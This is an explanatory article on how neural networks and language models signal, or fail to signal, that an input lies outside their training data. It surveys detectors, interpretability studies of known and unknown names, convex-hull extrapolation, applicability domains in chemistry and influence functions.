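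Suppose the constants in the pet classifier give 50% for cat and 30% and 20% for the other two classes. If a clear photograph of a cat adds 6 to the cat score, the network is 99.8% confident that it shows a cat. If the photograph adds only 1, confidence is 73%, and if it adds 0.1, confidence is 52.5%, close to the share of cats in the training data.

You can't tell from the confidence score alone that this has happened. A familiar but ambiguous picture might add 6 to both the cat and dog scores, which makes the network 62% confident in "cat". An unfamiliar picture that adds only 0.5 to the cat score also makes it 62% confident. If the constants are the logarithms of the three shares, the cat score before softmax is 5.3 for the familiar picture and −0.2 for the unfamiliar one. Softmax discards this difference, but a detector that uses the scores from before softmax can still use it.

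Kang and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets and measured how unusual each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. They gave sketches to networks trained on photographs, clip art to networks trained on product pictures, and skin images from other countries to a network that analysed skin lesions. The less a test set resembled the training data, the closer the outputs generally were to the blind guess.

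The only text dataset, of Amazon reviews, is weaker evidence. To make the new reviews more unusual, the experiment included only those the network had misclassified, and wrong answers tend to be less confident anyway.

The drift of a classifier's probabilities could simply result from all its outputs shrinking. Kang and colleagues therefore also looked at networks that predict a number together with its likely spread. If all the outputs shrank, the predicted spread would shrink too. Instead, it grew as the inputs became less familiar, towards the wide spread that suits a guess made without information about the input.

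Kang and colleagues found two exceptions. When they altered pictures of digits to fool a network, the representations grew and the output moved away from the blind guess. A network that estimates people's ages from their faces drifted as expected on blurred pictures, but speckled noise strengthened its representations and raised its age estimates, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The familiarity hypothesis can explain both exceptions if the altered pictures contained more of what the features respond to. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say when the drift will occur.

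An ordinary classifier makes poor use of the drift because it still picks the most probable class. Kang and colleagues compared one with a network that predicts a reward for each choice: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always picking the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so declining is the best choice without seeing the image. As the images became noisier, the predicted reward for each class moved towards this average and the network declined more often. The ordinary classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data.

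### Why confidence can still rise far away

The drift is compatible with the theorem that a ReLU network's confidence normally approaches 100% far from the training data, because the two results concern different changes to the input. The theorem is about multiplying one input by an ever larger number. Kang and colleagues compared different kinds of input at ordinary sizes, and their mathematical argument covers only inputs of length at most 1.

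Both results can hold for the same network. The theorem's formula for a class score is α(*v*·*x*) + *a*. If the picture is unfamiliar, the slopes *v*·*x* may be almost the same for every class, so the constants *a* largely determine the answer at α = 1. If the picture adds 0.1 to the cat score and nothing to the others, the pet classifier is 52.5% confident. If the same formula holds throughout, multiplying the picture by 60 raises that 0.1 to 6 and the confidence to 99.8%.

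At ordinary sizes, the drift can be small. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 82.5% confidence on smoothed noise, while a blind guess among the ten equally common classes would have a confidence of 10%.

### Measuring distance from the training examples

A detector can also compare a new hidden representation *z* with those of the training examples. One method, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the mean μ꜀ of each class *c* and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the representations vary around their class means. The detector's score is the squared distance to the nearest mean:

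*M*(*z*) = min꜀ (*z* − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ꜀)

The Σ⁻¹ makes a step count for more in a direction where the training representations hardly vary. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the *k*-th closest training representation, *z*₍ₖ₎:

*N*ₖ(*z*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

Sivaprasad and Fritz use a variant for their familiarity score, which adds up the distances to the two closest training representations.

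Suppose the last hidden layer has two units and the training examples have these representations:

- Class A: (2, 1), (6, 1), (4, 0.5) and (4, 1.5)
- Class B: (2, 5), (6, 5), (4, 4.5) and (4, 5.5)

The class means are (4, 1) and (4, 5). The variance around them is 2 in the first direction and 0.125 in the second, and the covariance is zero. A new representation at (7, 1) is 3 units from the mean of class A in the first direction, so *M* is 3²/2, or 4.5. One at (4, 3) is 2 units from either mean in the second direction, so *M* is 2²/0.125, or 32.

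| New representation | Plain distance to nearest mean | *M* | *N*₁ | *N*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.04 |
| (4, 3) | 2 | 32 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The input (7, 1) is less familiar by plain distance to the nearest mean. But (4, 3) is much less familiar by Mahalanobis distance, because neither class varies much in the direction of that point. The nearest-neighbour detector also ranks (4, 3) as less familiar if *k* is 1, but not if *k* is 2. The training examples are the same in every column, so which input counts as less familiar depends on how we measure distance.

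The network's weights don't contain the class means and covariance matrix that a Mahalanobis detector needs, or the training representations that a nearest-neighbour detector needs. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that the Mahalanobis method would do worse than the top class score because it weights features by how much they vary across the training set, not by their relevance to each class. In their tests on CIFAR-10 it did do worse, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.88 for the top class score.

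### Known and unknown names in language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can easily produce a fluent sentence about a person who doesn't exist. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs inside models that a name was unfamiliar to them. They studied the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, all small by current standards.

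They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. These labels record what a model could recall, which is only indirect evidence of what its training data contained.

To search the hidden representations, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds a hidden representation *x* from a large dictionary of directions *d*ⱼ:

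*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Training penalizes the autoencoder for errors in the rebuilt representation and for each nonzero *a*ⱼ, so it uses only a few directions for each representation. Researchers can often work out what a direction stands for from the texts that activate it.

For each direction, they took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. A direction active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They calculated this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and picked the direction whose lowest score across the four was highest, so that it had to work for all of them. They excluded directions that were often active on random text. They found a direction for unknown names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

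The directions that separated the names best were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the direction for known names, while "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the one for unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the directions on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The directions for unknown names were more active on these titles and the directions for known names were less active, though some of the titles may have appeared in the training data in other contexts.

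To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden representation, replacing *x* with *x* + α*d*. The chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model normally refused to answer some of 100 questions about unknown names. Steering towards "unknown" made it refuse nearly all of them, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Steering towards "known" reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

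The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama. The steering was also very strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as a typical hidden representation in those layers. The steering experiments therefore show that the direction can control refusals, but not how much it normally contributes to them. The drop in refusals when the direction is removed is better evidence that the model normally uses it.

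Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. The chat model's refusals depended on the same directions, so the later training apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Even after this training, the signal did not reliably affect the answer. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. This is strong evidence that the output leaves out information from the hidden layers.

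### Refusal by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a familiar name prevents a refusal in another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers work for Anthropic, which made the model. They built an approximate copy with features that are easier to interpret, traced how these features affect one another, and checked the results by changing features in the original model.

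The model completed the plain-text sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as a question to an assistant, it apologized and replied that it could find no such sports figure. In the question format, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default. Features for unknown names reinforce this group and also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. A name like Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

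This arrangement resembles the familiarity hypothesis for images. The model refuses unless something familiar suppresses the refusal, so it doesn't need to detect anything special about Michael Batkin. This also explains how a direction can be active for unknown names in general, even though those names have little in common.

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes made it give answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required large changes. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

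A familiar name can also suppress a refusal when the model lacks the particular fact. In one example, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

### Estimating training frequency

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared hidden representations with actual counts from the training data. They used two OLMo models and GPT-J, whose training data is available to researchers. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they looked for a formula that turns the representation *s* of a musician into the representation *o* from which the model predicts the instrument:

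*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

They fitted *W* and *b* on eight examples and tested whether the same formula worked for other musicians. They used it to edit representations, for example to make the model predict "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, and recorded how often the edits succeeded.

The success rate for a relation correlated strongly with how often its pairs, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet, appeared together in the training text (*r* = 0.82). It correlated less strongly with how often the musician (0.66) or the instrument (0.59) appeared at all. Average success rates rose above 90% for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could examine the OLMo models at several points during training, and relations above the threshold had high success rates even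 early on.

A model may have training data on a relation even when edits often fail. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and edits succeeded in 44% of cases. But with a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to estimate training frequencies from these measurements, using some relations to fit it and others to test it. Its estimates of how often an object such as "The Beatles" appeared in OLMo's training data were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Estimates based only on the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer were hardly better than always guessing the average. The hidden representations therefore contained information about the training data that was largely missing from these output measures. The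 method partly carried over between models. When fitted on OLMo, it estimated frequencies in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% using output probabilities.

Knowing how often the names "John Lennon" and "the Beatles" appeared together, however, would be more useful for judging whether the data support the claim that Lennon sang in the band. The estimates of these joint counts were barely better than guessing the average. Estimates for single names could also be far off. The method estimated that Princess Diana appeared 5,826 times in GPT-J's training data when it used Prince William's link to his mother, and 131 times when it used Prince Harry's. The actual count was 27,094.

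## The view that a familiar domain has no fixed boundary

According to a third view, whether an input is familiar often has no definite answer. The first two views differ on whether hidden layers keep the evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but both assume that it either is or isn't. A molecule with one new side chain resembles the training data in some ways and differs from it in others, and the data alone don't determine which ways matter. If so, even with a network whose hidden layers discarded nothing, someone would have to define the familiar domain before anyone could tell whether an input belongs to it.

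### Inside and outside the training data

The obvious place to draw a boundary is around the training points themselves, which for the five measurements in the straight-line example means at −2 and 2. The convex hull extends this idea to more dimensions. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, a new point *z* is in the hull of the training points *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ if it is a weighted average of them:

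*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. A prediction at a point inside or on the edge of the hull is interpolation, and any other prediction is extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that deep networks almost never interpolate on this definition. They rely on a theorem, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi, about *N* training points and one new point drawn uniformly from a *d*-dimensional ball. As they state it, when *d* grows, the chance that the new point falls in the hull approaches 1 if *N* is above 2^(*d*/2)/*d* and 0 if *N* is below it. In 100 dimensions, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion examples. ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has about a million training images, each consisting of 150,528 numbers.

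Even 11 trillion points are far too few. With positions measured from the centre of the ball, any point *y* in the hull is a weighted average of the *x*ᵢ, so |*y*|² is the same weighted average of the products *y*·*x*ᵢ. At least one of those products must then be as large as |*y*|², which puts *y* inside the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to that *x*ᵢ. The smaller ball has at most half the radius of the big one and therefore at most 1/2ᵈ of its volume. There are *N* such balls, so the hull fills at most *N*/2ᵈ of the big ball. With 11 trillion points in 100 dimensions, a new point has less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of falling in the hull, and an even chance would take at least 6 × 10²⁹ points. The stated threshold is therefore wrong as a condition for interpolation, but correcting it strengthens the conclusion. Elsewhere in the paper, Balestriero and colleagues put the required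 number at around 2ᵈ.

Photographs don't fill a ball evenly, and many researchers think they lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues found that the chance of a new point falling inside the hull of the data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not on the dimension of the surface. For example, one number is enough to give a position on a circle, but a new point on the circle lies outside the hull of the others, however many there are, unless it coincides with one of them.

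They then tested real images. They cut small patches from the centres of pictures, or shrank whole pictures, and counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images. The share dropped exponentially as they kept more pixels, and it was negligible well before they reached full size. For learned representations, they took the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet produces for each image and selected 10, 20 or 30 of them at random:

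| Images | In the hull, 10 numbers | In the hull, 20 numbers | In the hull, 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, examined a complete hidden representation, the 64 numbers in the last hidden layer of a 20-layer network. Every test image in the standard collections they tested fell outside the hull there too. The images were not very far outside it; for CIFAR-10, their distances ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. But when Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each test image with the nearest point on the hull, a network's accuracy fell from over 90% to 33%. The part of an image that lies outside the hull evidently includes much of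 what the network needs to recognise it.

An input outside the hull may therefore still be supported by the training data. These test images come from the same collections as the training images, and networks label most of them correctly. If support ended at the hull, nearly every correct answer an image classifier gives would be unsupported. An input inside the hull may also lack support. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, point out that the hull of points on a circle includes the middle, where there may be no data.

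In tables with fewer columns, a position outside the hull is a mild warning that a prediction may be wrong. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, trained three kinds of classifier on 109 public datasets and compared their F1 scores inside and outside the hull. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) The average score fell from 0.82 inside to 0.78 outside for logistic regression, from 0.85 to 0.76 for support vector machines, and from 0.88 to 0.82 for random forests. None of the three is a neural network. Barbiero and colleagues also note that the test becomes useless once there are more features than training points, because a new point then almost never falls in the hull. For this reason, a photograph's position outside the hull doesn't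 indicate that the prediction is unreliable.

### Why a model of the training data is not enough

The hull treats crowded and empty regions alike. A generative model avoids this by estimating the density *p*(*x*), which is high where training examples are common and low where they are rare. It seems natural to call an input foreign if its density is low. Li and colleagues argue that this answers a different question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* came from some other source are:

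odds before seeing *x* × *p*(*x* | other source) / *p*(*x*)

A model of the training data gives only *p*(*x*), the denominator of the ratio. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data come from N(2, 1). The ratio is then exp(2*x* − 2). The values in the last column below apply when the two sources are equally common.

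| *x* | Density of familiar data | Density of foreign data | Ratio | Chance that *x* is foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.00013 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 | 88% |

The familiar density is the same at −2 and 2, so a detector that uses density alone must treat these two inputs alike, even though the ratio is about 3,000 times as high at 2 as at −2. The ratio also depends on the foreign data, so it can change while the training data stay the same. If the foreign data came from N(−2, 1) instead, the ratios at −2 and 2 would swap. If they came from a faulty sensor that always returns roughly the average reading, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio would be 10 at *x* = 0 and practically zero at −2 and 2, so the most typical value would be the one most likely to be foreign.

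A perfect model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting foreign data than a terrible one. If the foreign data come from N(2, 1), ranking inputs by their true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them by *x* gives 0.92, the best possible. A normal distribution with a mean far below zero ranks inputs almost exactly by *x*, although it fits the familiar data very badly. Li and colleagues also found that detection can improve as fit worsens in image networks. They fitted one normal distribution per class to the hidden representations of ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced the fitted covariances with a crude default. The fit got worse, but the detection of foreign images steadily improved. With another type of generative model, trained on faces, a better fit did not reliably improve the detection of CIFAR-10 pictures.

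Density also depends on the scale used to record the input. Suppose we replace each *x* with its percentile among the familiar data, so that 0 becomes 50 and 2 becomes 97.7. Familiar inputs are now spread evenly from 0 to 100, so every value has the same density and no input looks unusual. The ratio is unchanged, still 7.4 at the 97.7th percentile, because the rescaling multiplies its top and bottom by the same factor.

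If a network lacks examples from outside its familiar domain, developers could supply some. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like its familiar classes than like cups or skyscrapers. The extra class helps with unfamiliar inputs that resemble its examples, so developers have to guess in advance what kinds of input the network will receive.

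### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether any method could avoid this problem. They use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which studies when enough training examples guarantee, with high probability, a rule close to the best one available. They derive a condition that must hold for out-of-distribution detection to be learnable in this sense, and use it to prove that in several settings no algorithm can learn it. They add that some assumptions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

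The normal distributions above can illustrate how learning fails, though this example is not one of their proofs. Suppose that the foreign data come either from N(2, 1) or from N(−2, 1), that half of all inputs are foreign, and that the training data are all familiar. A designer who knew that the source was N(2, 1) would flag every *x* above 1 and misjudge 16% of inputs. If the source were really N(−2, 1), this rule would miss 99.9% of the foreign inputs. A designer who didn't know the source would be safest flagging anything more than about 1.34 away from zero, which misjudges 22% of inputs in either case. Adding more familiar training data would not reduce the 22%, because those data contain no information about which foreign source is the real one.

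Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the existing theory is too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one number of examples to be enough for every case the theory allows, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the number depend on the case. Under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, several negative results become positive, and Garov and Chaudhuri give algorithms for all the learnable cases. This matters where more data would eventually help, but not in the example with two possible sources, where no amount of familiar data is enough. Detection has to start from some assumption about what foreign inputs are like, and the theorems help work out which assumptions are sufficient.

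### Domains defined by error

Chemists and materials scientists often need to know whether a model that predicts, say, the strength of a steel will work for a new alloy. They call the range of inputs on which a model is reliable its applicability domain. One way to define it precisely is to set a limit on the error and take the domain to be the region where the error stays below that limit. This doesn't require describing every possible foreign source. Schultz and colleagues accept that a domain has no "unique, universal definition", and they treat this as a reason to state a definition and test it.

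Their method starts with a table of features for each material, such as averages of the properties of its elements. They rescale every feature to the same spread, place a small bump over each training example and add up the bumps, a technique called kernel density estimation (KDE). The dissimilarity of a new material *x* is:

*d*(*x*) = 1 − KDE(*x*) / (highest KDE at any training example)

A *d* of 0 means that *x* is where the training examples are most crowded, and a *d* of 1 means that no bump reaches it.

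Suppose there is one feature, with training examples at 0, 0.5, 1 and 4, and each example adds a bump of height 1 − *u*² at distance *u*, falling to zero at a distance of 1. The total is highest at 0.5, where it is 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.5. At 2.5, which is inside the convex hull, the total is zero, so *d* is 1. At 4.5, which is outside the hull, the total is 0.75, so *d* is 0.7. A gap in the middle of the data can therefore count as less familiar than a point just beyond the edge.

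Schultz and colleagues then needed to know which predictions really were reliable, and they tried four definitions:

- An expert would consider the material chemically similar to the training materials.
- The error of the individual prediction is smaller than the typical distance of a training value from the average.
- A group of predictions with similar *d* has a smaller root-mean-square error than a model that always predicts the average.
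- The model's estimates of its own uncertainty, for such a group, are more accurate than a similarly naive baseline.

For each definition they looked for the cutoff on *d* that best separated reliable from unreliable predictions, as measured by F1.

They used one artificial dataset and four sets of real measurements or calculations, which covered the movement of impurities in metals, the strength of steels, the embrittlement of steels by radiation and the temperatures at which superconductors work. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, including groups of neural networks. A random test set would have been too similar to the training data, so they also sorted the examples into two or three clusters, trained on all but one and tested on the one left out.

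Error generally rose with dissimilarity. For a random forest that predicted steel strength, groups of predictions with *d* above 0.85 did worse than always guessing the average, and all the other groups did better. In 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, a cutoff on *d* perfectly separated reliable from unreliable groups. But each combination had only about ten groups, and Schultz and colleagues chose the cutoff on the same groups they used to score it, which they acknowledge can inflate the result.

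Individual predictions were harder to judge. The F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.95, but in seven of the 20 combinations the best cutoff accepted essentially every prediction. For the combination of superconductors and random forests, 62% of the predictions were reliable both before and after filtering. A stricter cutoff could have raised that share, but it would also have rejected good predictions. The chemical definition involved the same trade-off for impurities in metals. For 95% of the accepted materials to be chemically similar, the cutoff had to be so strict that it accepted only 20% of the similar materials.

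One of their checks shows that an input can be close to the training data without the data supporting the model's prediction for it. They shuffled the values the model had to predict, so the inputs were no longer related to the answers. Every input kept its position and its *d*, but all the predictions became useless, even where the data was densest. Distance is informative only if nearby inputs tend to have similar answers, and *d* cannot show whether they do.

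### Rival measures of the domain

*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) compares measures of this kind. The drug company GSK sponsored the work, with vaccine production in mind. Some measures, such as leverage or the distance to the fifth-closest training example, use only the inputs. Others use the model. The simplest of these is the spread of predictions from several copies of a model, each trained on a random sample of the data, on the theory that the predictions will differ where the data constrain the copies weakly.

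They sorted the test predictions from most to least trustworthy according to each measure, and counted how many they could accept before the average error passed a limit. Using the spread of predictions, they could accept 62% of the test data on average across five datasets, compared with 48% using leverage and 46% using the distance to the fifth neighbour. The order changed between datasets. For house prices in California, they could accept 68% using leverage and 48% using the spread, but for the energy use of buildings, they could accept 27% using leverage and 75% using the spread.

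A Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, covered 68% when it judged its own predictions but only 45% when it judged other models' predictions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a more accurate predictor raises coverage however good the judging is, as Khurshid and colleagues note of their measure in general.

Khurshid and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their test inputs were as familiar as the training inputs. Their results mainly show which predictions on familiar inputs are unreliable, not whether a model's own uncertainty estimates are more useful than distance on unfamiliar ones. Schultz and colleagues withheld whole clusters and found that uncertainty estimates based on the spread of predictions generally became less accurate as *d* rose. The spread is therefore least dependable for inputs far from the training data, which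 matter most here. A sensible system would use distance to decide when to stop trusting the spread.

The error limit is also somewhat arbitrary in both evaluations. Khurshid and colleagues set theirs at the 25th percentile of the cumulative errors because it gave a reasonable balance in their setting, and they warn that another limit could rank the measures differently.

### Atomic nuclei and drug molecules

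Nuclear physics provides an example of networks making predictions outside their training data. Physicists can measure the masses of only some nuclei and need predictions for others with more neutrons or protons. *Nuclear mass predictions based on convolutional neural network* (2024) compares networks with WS4, a model based on nuclear theory, on two series of nuclei. In one, the isotopes of meitnerium, WS4's error drifted from about +1.0 to −2.5 million electronvolts as the number of neutrons increased. The networks did much better within the range of their training data, but their predictions fluctuated noticeably beyond it. A network combined with WS4 did best both inside and outside that range.

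The combined model changed the assumption about how mass depends on the numbers of protons and neutrons, though the training masses were no closer to the new nuclei. Adding an *x*² term similarly changed the leverage of the same five measurements. A nucleus can be too far from the data for a bare network to predict reliably, but close enough for a network that only has to correct a physical theory. *Validating neural-network refinements of nuclear mass models* (2017) describes a similar combination, which significantly improved predictions for masses left out of the training. A stricter test used nearly 50 masses that first appeared in a newer compilation than the one used for training.

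Drug research offers a harder test, on much larger networks. Co-folding methods such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shape of a protein together with the position, or pose, of a small molecule (a ligand) that binds to it. In *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) collected 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the training cutoff of four such methods, and sorted them by how similar the ligand and its binding pocket were to those in the training data. According to a summary on PREreview, a site where scientists review preprints, accuracy declined significantly. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the methods "largely memorise ligand poses" from their training data.

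The date of a structure is a poor guide to how new it is. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, which hosts a version of this test for other researchers, divides 2,073 of the structures by similarity:

| Similarity to the training data (0–100) | Structures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 76 | 4% |
| 20 to 40 | 255 | 12% |
| 40 to 60 | 573 | 28% |
| 60 to 80 | 692 | 33% |
| 80 and above | 477 | 23% |

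All of these structures are newer than the training data, but more than half have a similarity of at least 60. A method could fail on every structure in the lowest-similarity group and lose less than four percentage points of overall accuracy. A single average score for all the "new" structures would therefore hide most of the decline.

Škrinjar and colleagues also found that the weakness was worst for ligands that appeared in only one pocket in the training data. Predictions were moderately better for cofactors, which are helper molecules that bind to many different proteins. This pattern fits the idea of support better than it fits a plain count of similar examples, since the network can learn from a ligand seen in several pockets which parts of its pose depend on the pocket. Morehead and Cheng (2024), who built a separate benchmark called PoseBench, likewise found that AlphaFold 3 had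 trouble with new binding poses.

A later study was more encouraging. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested three methods on 489 ligands bound to a single coronavirus protein, using structures determined after the training cutoffs. Each method placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of their measured positions, and AlphaFold 3 correctly placed some that bore little resemblance to any ligand in its training data. Reviewers noted that the methods missed rare changes in the protein's shape. The two findings are compatible because the coronavirus study varied only the ligand, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared both the ligand and the pocket. The same structure can be unfamiliar by one measure and fairly familiar by the other.

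### Who chooses the features and the limit

Distance from the training data predicts error fairly well for groups of predictions and much less well for single ones. It also has to be measured using features that bear on the answer. Schultz and colleagues picked 25 features for their data on impurities, and larger sets of several hundred made the domain labels less accurate, lowering F1 by about 0.09. Someone who understands the problem can often choose the features for a table of chemical properties. For photographs, the features usually come from a hidden representation, so the domain can't account for information the hidden layers have discarded. Schultz and colleagues suggest applying their method to hidden representations but have not tried it.

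Whoever will bear the consequences of a mistake has to set the limit on acceptable error. On their artificial dataset, Schultz and colleagues first counted a prediction as reliable if its error was below the typical spread of the values, and the best cutoff on *d* was 1.00. When they tightened the limit to a quarter of the spread, the best cutoff fell to 0.74. At a hundredth of the spread it was 0.27, and even then only 19% of the accepted predictions met the limit. The model and the data were the same each time. A chemist who wants a rough list of candidates and an engineer certifying a reactor vessel could therefore use the same model and correctly set different boundaries for its domain.

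So the domain has no boundary that a network could indicate until people choose the features and the limit that define it. After that, whether an input lies inside is a factual question, and tests on withheld data can help answer it. The choice matters much less for some inputs than for others. Night scenes are a borderline case for a model trained on daytime images, but no sensible choice would put a photograph of a knee in the domain of a chest X-ray classifier. A vague boundary would therefore not explain why the classifier was 98% confident about the knee.

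## The view that support must be checked outside the network

Suppose five measurements at *x* = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 all lie exactly on the line *y* = *x*. A least-squares fit to them gives that line, and so does a fit to five measurements on the same line at *x* = 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Both fitted models predict 10 at *x* = 10, but the leverage there is 10.2 with the first set of measurements and 0.2 with the second. The two models are identical, so nobody can tell from the model alone how well the data support its prediction.

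The fourth view generalizes from cases like this because support depends on training data that the finished model no longer holds. Even if the hidden layers preserved every detail of an input, the network would have only a description of that input and no training data to compare it with.

Admittedly, a deep network differs from a straight line in having millions of weights, so two different training sets would almost never produce the same network, and the weights carry some traces of the data. Merullo and colleagues used such traces to estimate training frequencies, but they first had to fit their estimator on true counts from the training text. It is therefore more defensible to say that the layers provide clues about support, which must be checked with data or experiments from outside the network, than to say that they reveal nothing.

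### Estimating the effect of one training example

The obvious check is to delete a training example, retrain the network and see whether its answer changes. Checking each of a million examples this way would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the change without retraining. Influence functions come from robust statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) credits Koh and Liang with introducing them to deep learning in 2017.

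The loss on example *z* with weights θ is ℓ(*z*, θ), and the average loss over all *n* training examples is *J*(θ). Ideally, training finds the weights θ₀ that minimize *J*. Deleting *z* means minimizing *J*(θ) − ℓ(*z*, θ)/*n* instead.

1. At the new minimum the slope is zero, so ∇*J*(θ) = ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)/*n*. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of the slopes with respect to each weight.
2. Close to θ₀, where the slope of *J* was zero, ∇*J*(θ) ≈ *H*(θ − θ₀). *H*, the Hessian, records the curvature of *J*, or how quickly each slope changes as each weight changes.
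3. Combining these, and using the example's gradient at the old weights, gives the shift in the weights: θ − θ₀ ≈ *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*)/*n*.
4. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a test example *z*′ gives the change in that loss:

change in ℓ(*z*′) ≈ ∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*) / *n*

The terms are read from right to left. The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pulled the weights, the inverse curvature converts this pull into a distance, and the test gradient converts the distance into a change in loss. A positive result means that deleting *z* would make the network worse on *z*′. Replacing the test gradient with the gradient of the prediction gives the change in the prediction instead of the change in loss.

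Suppose the measurements at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The fitted line has height 1 at zero and slope 1, so it predicts 11 at *x* = 10. Without the last measurement, the line would be flat and the prediction would be 0. The formula estimates that deleting this measurement lowers the prediction by 4.4, but the true drop is 11. For the middle measurement, it estimates a rise of 0.2, but the true rise is 0.25. The estimates correctly show that the last measurement matters far more, but they understate both effects because each example's gradient changes as the weights move. For a straight line, the estimate equals the true change multiplied by one minus the deleted point's leverage. This factor is 0.4 for the last measurement.

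In a deep network, *H* is as large as the covariance matrix in the variance formula, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that *J* has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is usually true of a neural network.

### How well the estimates match retraining

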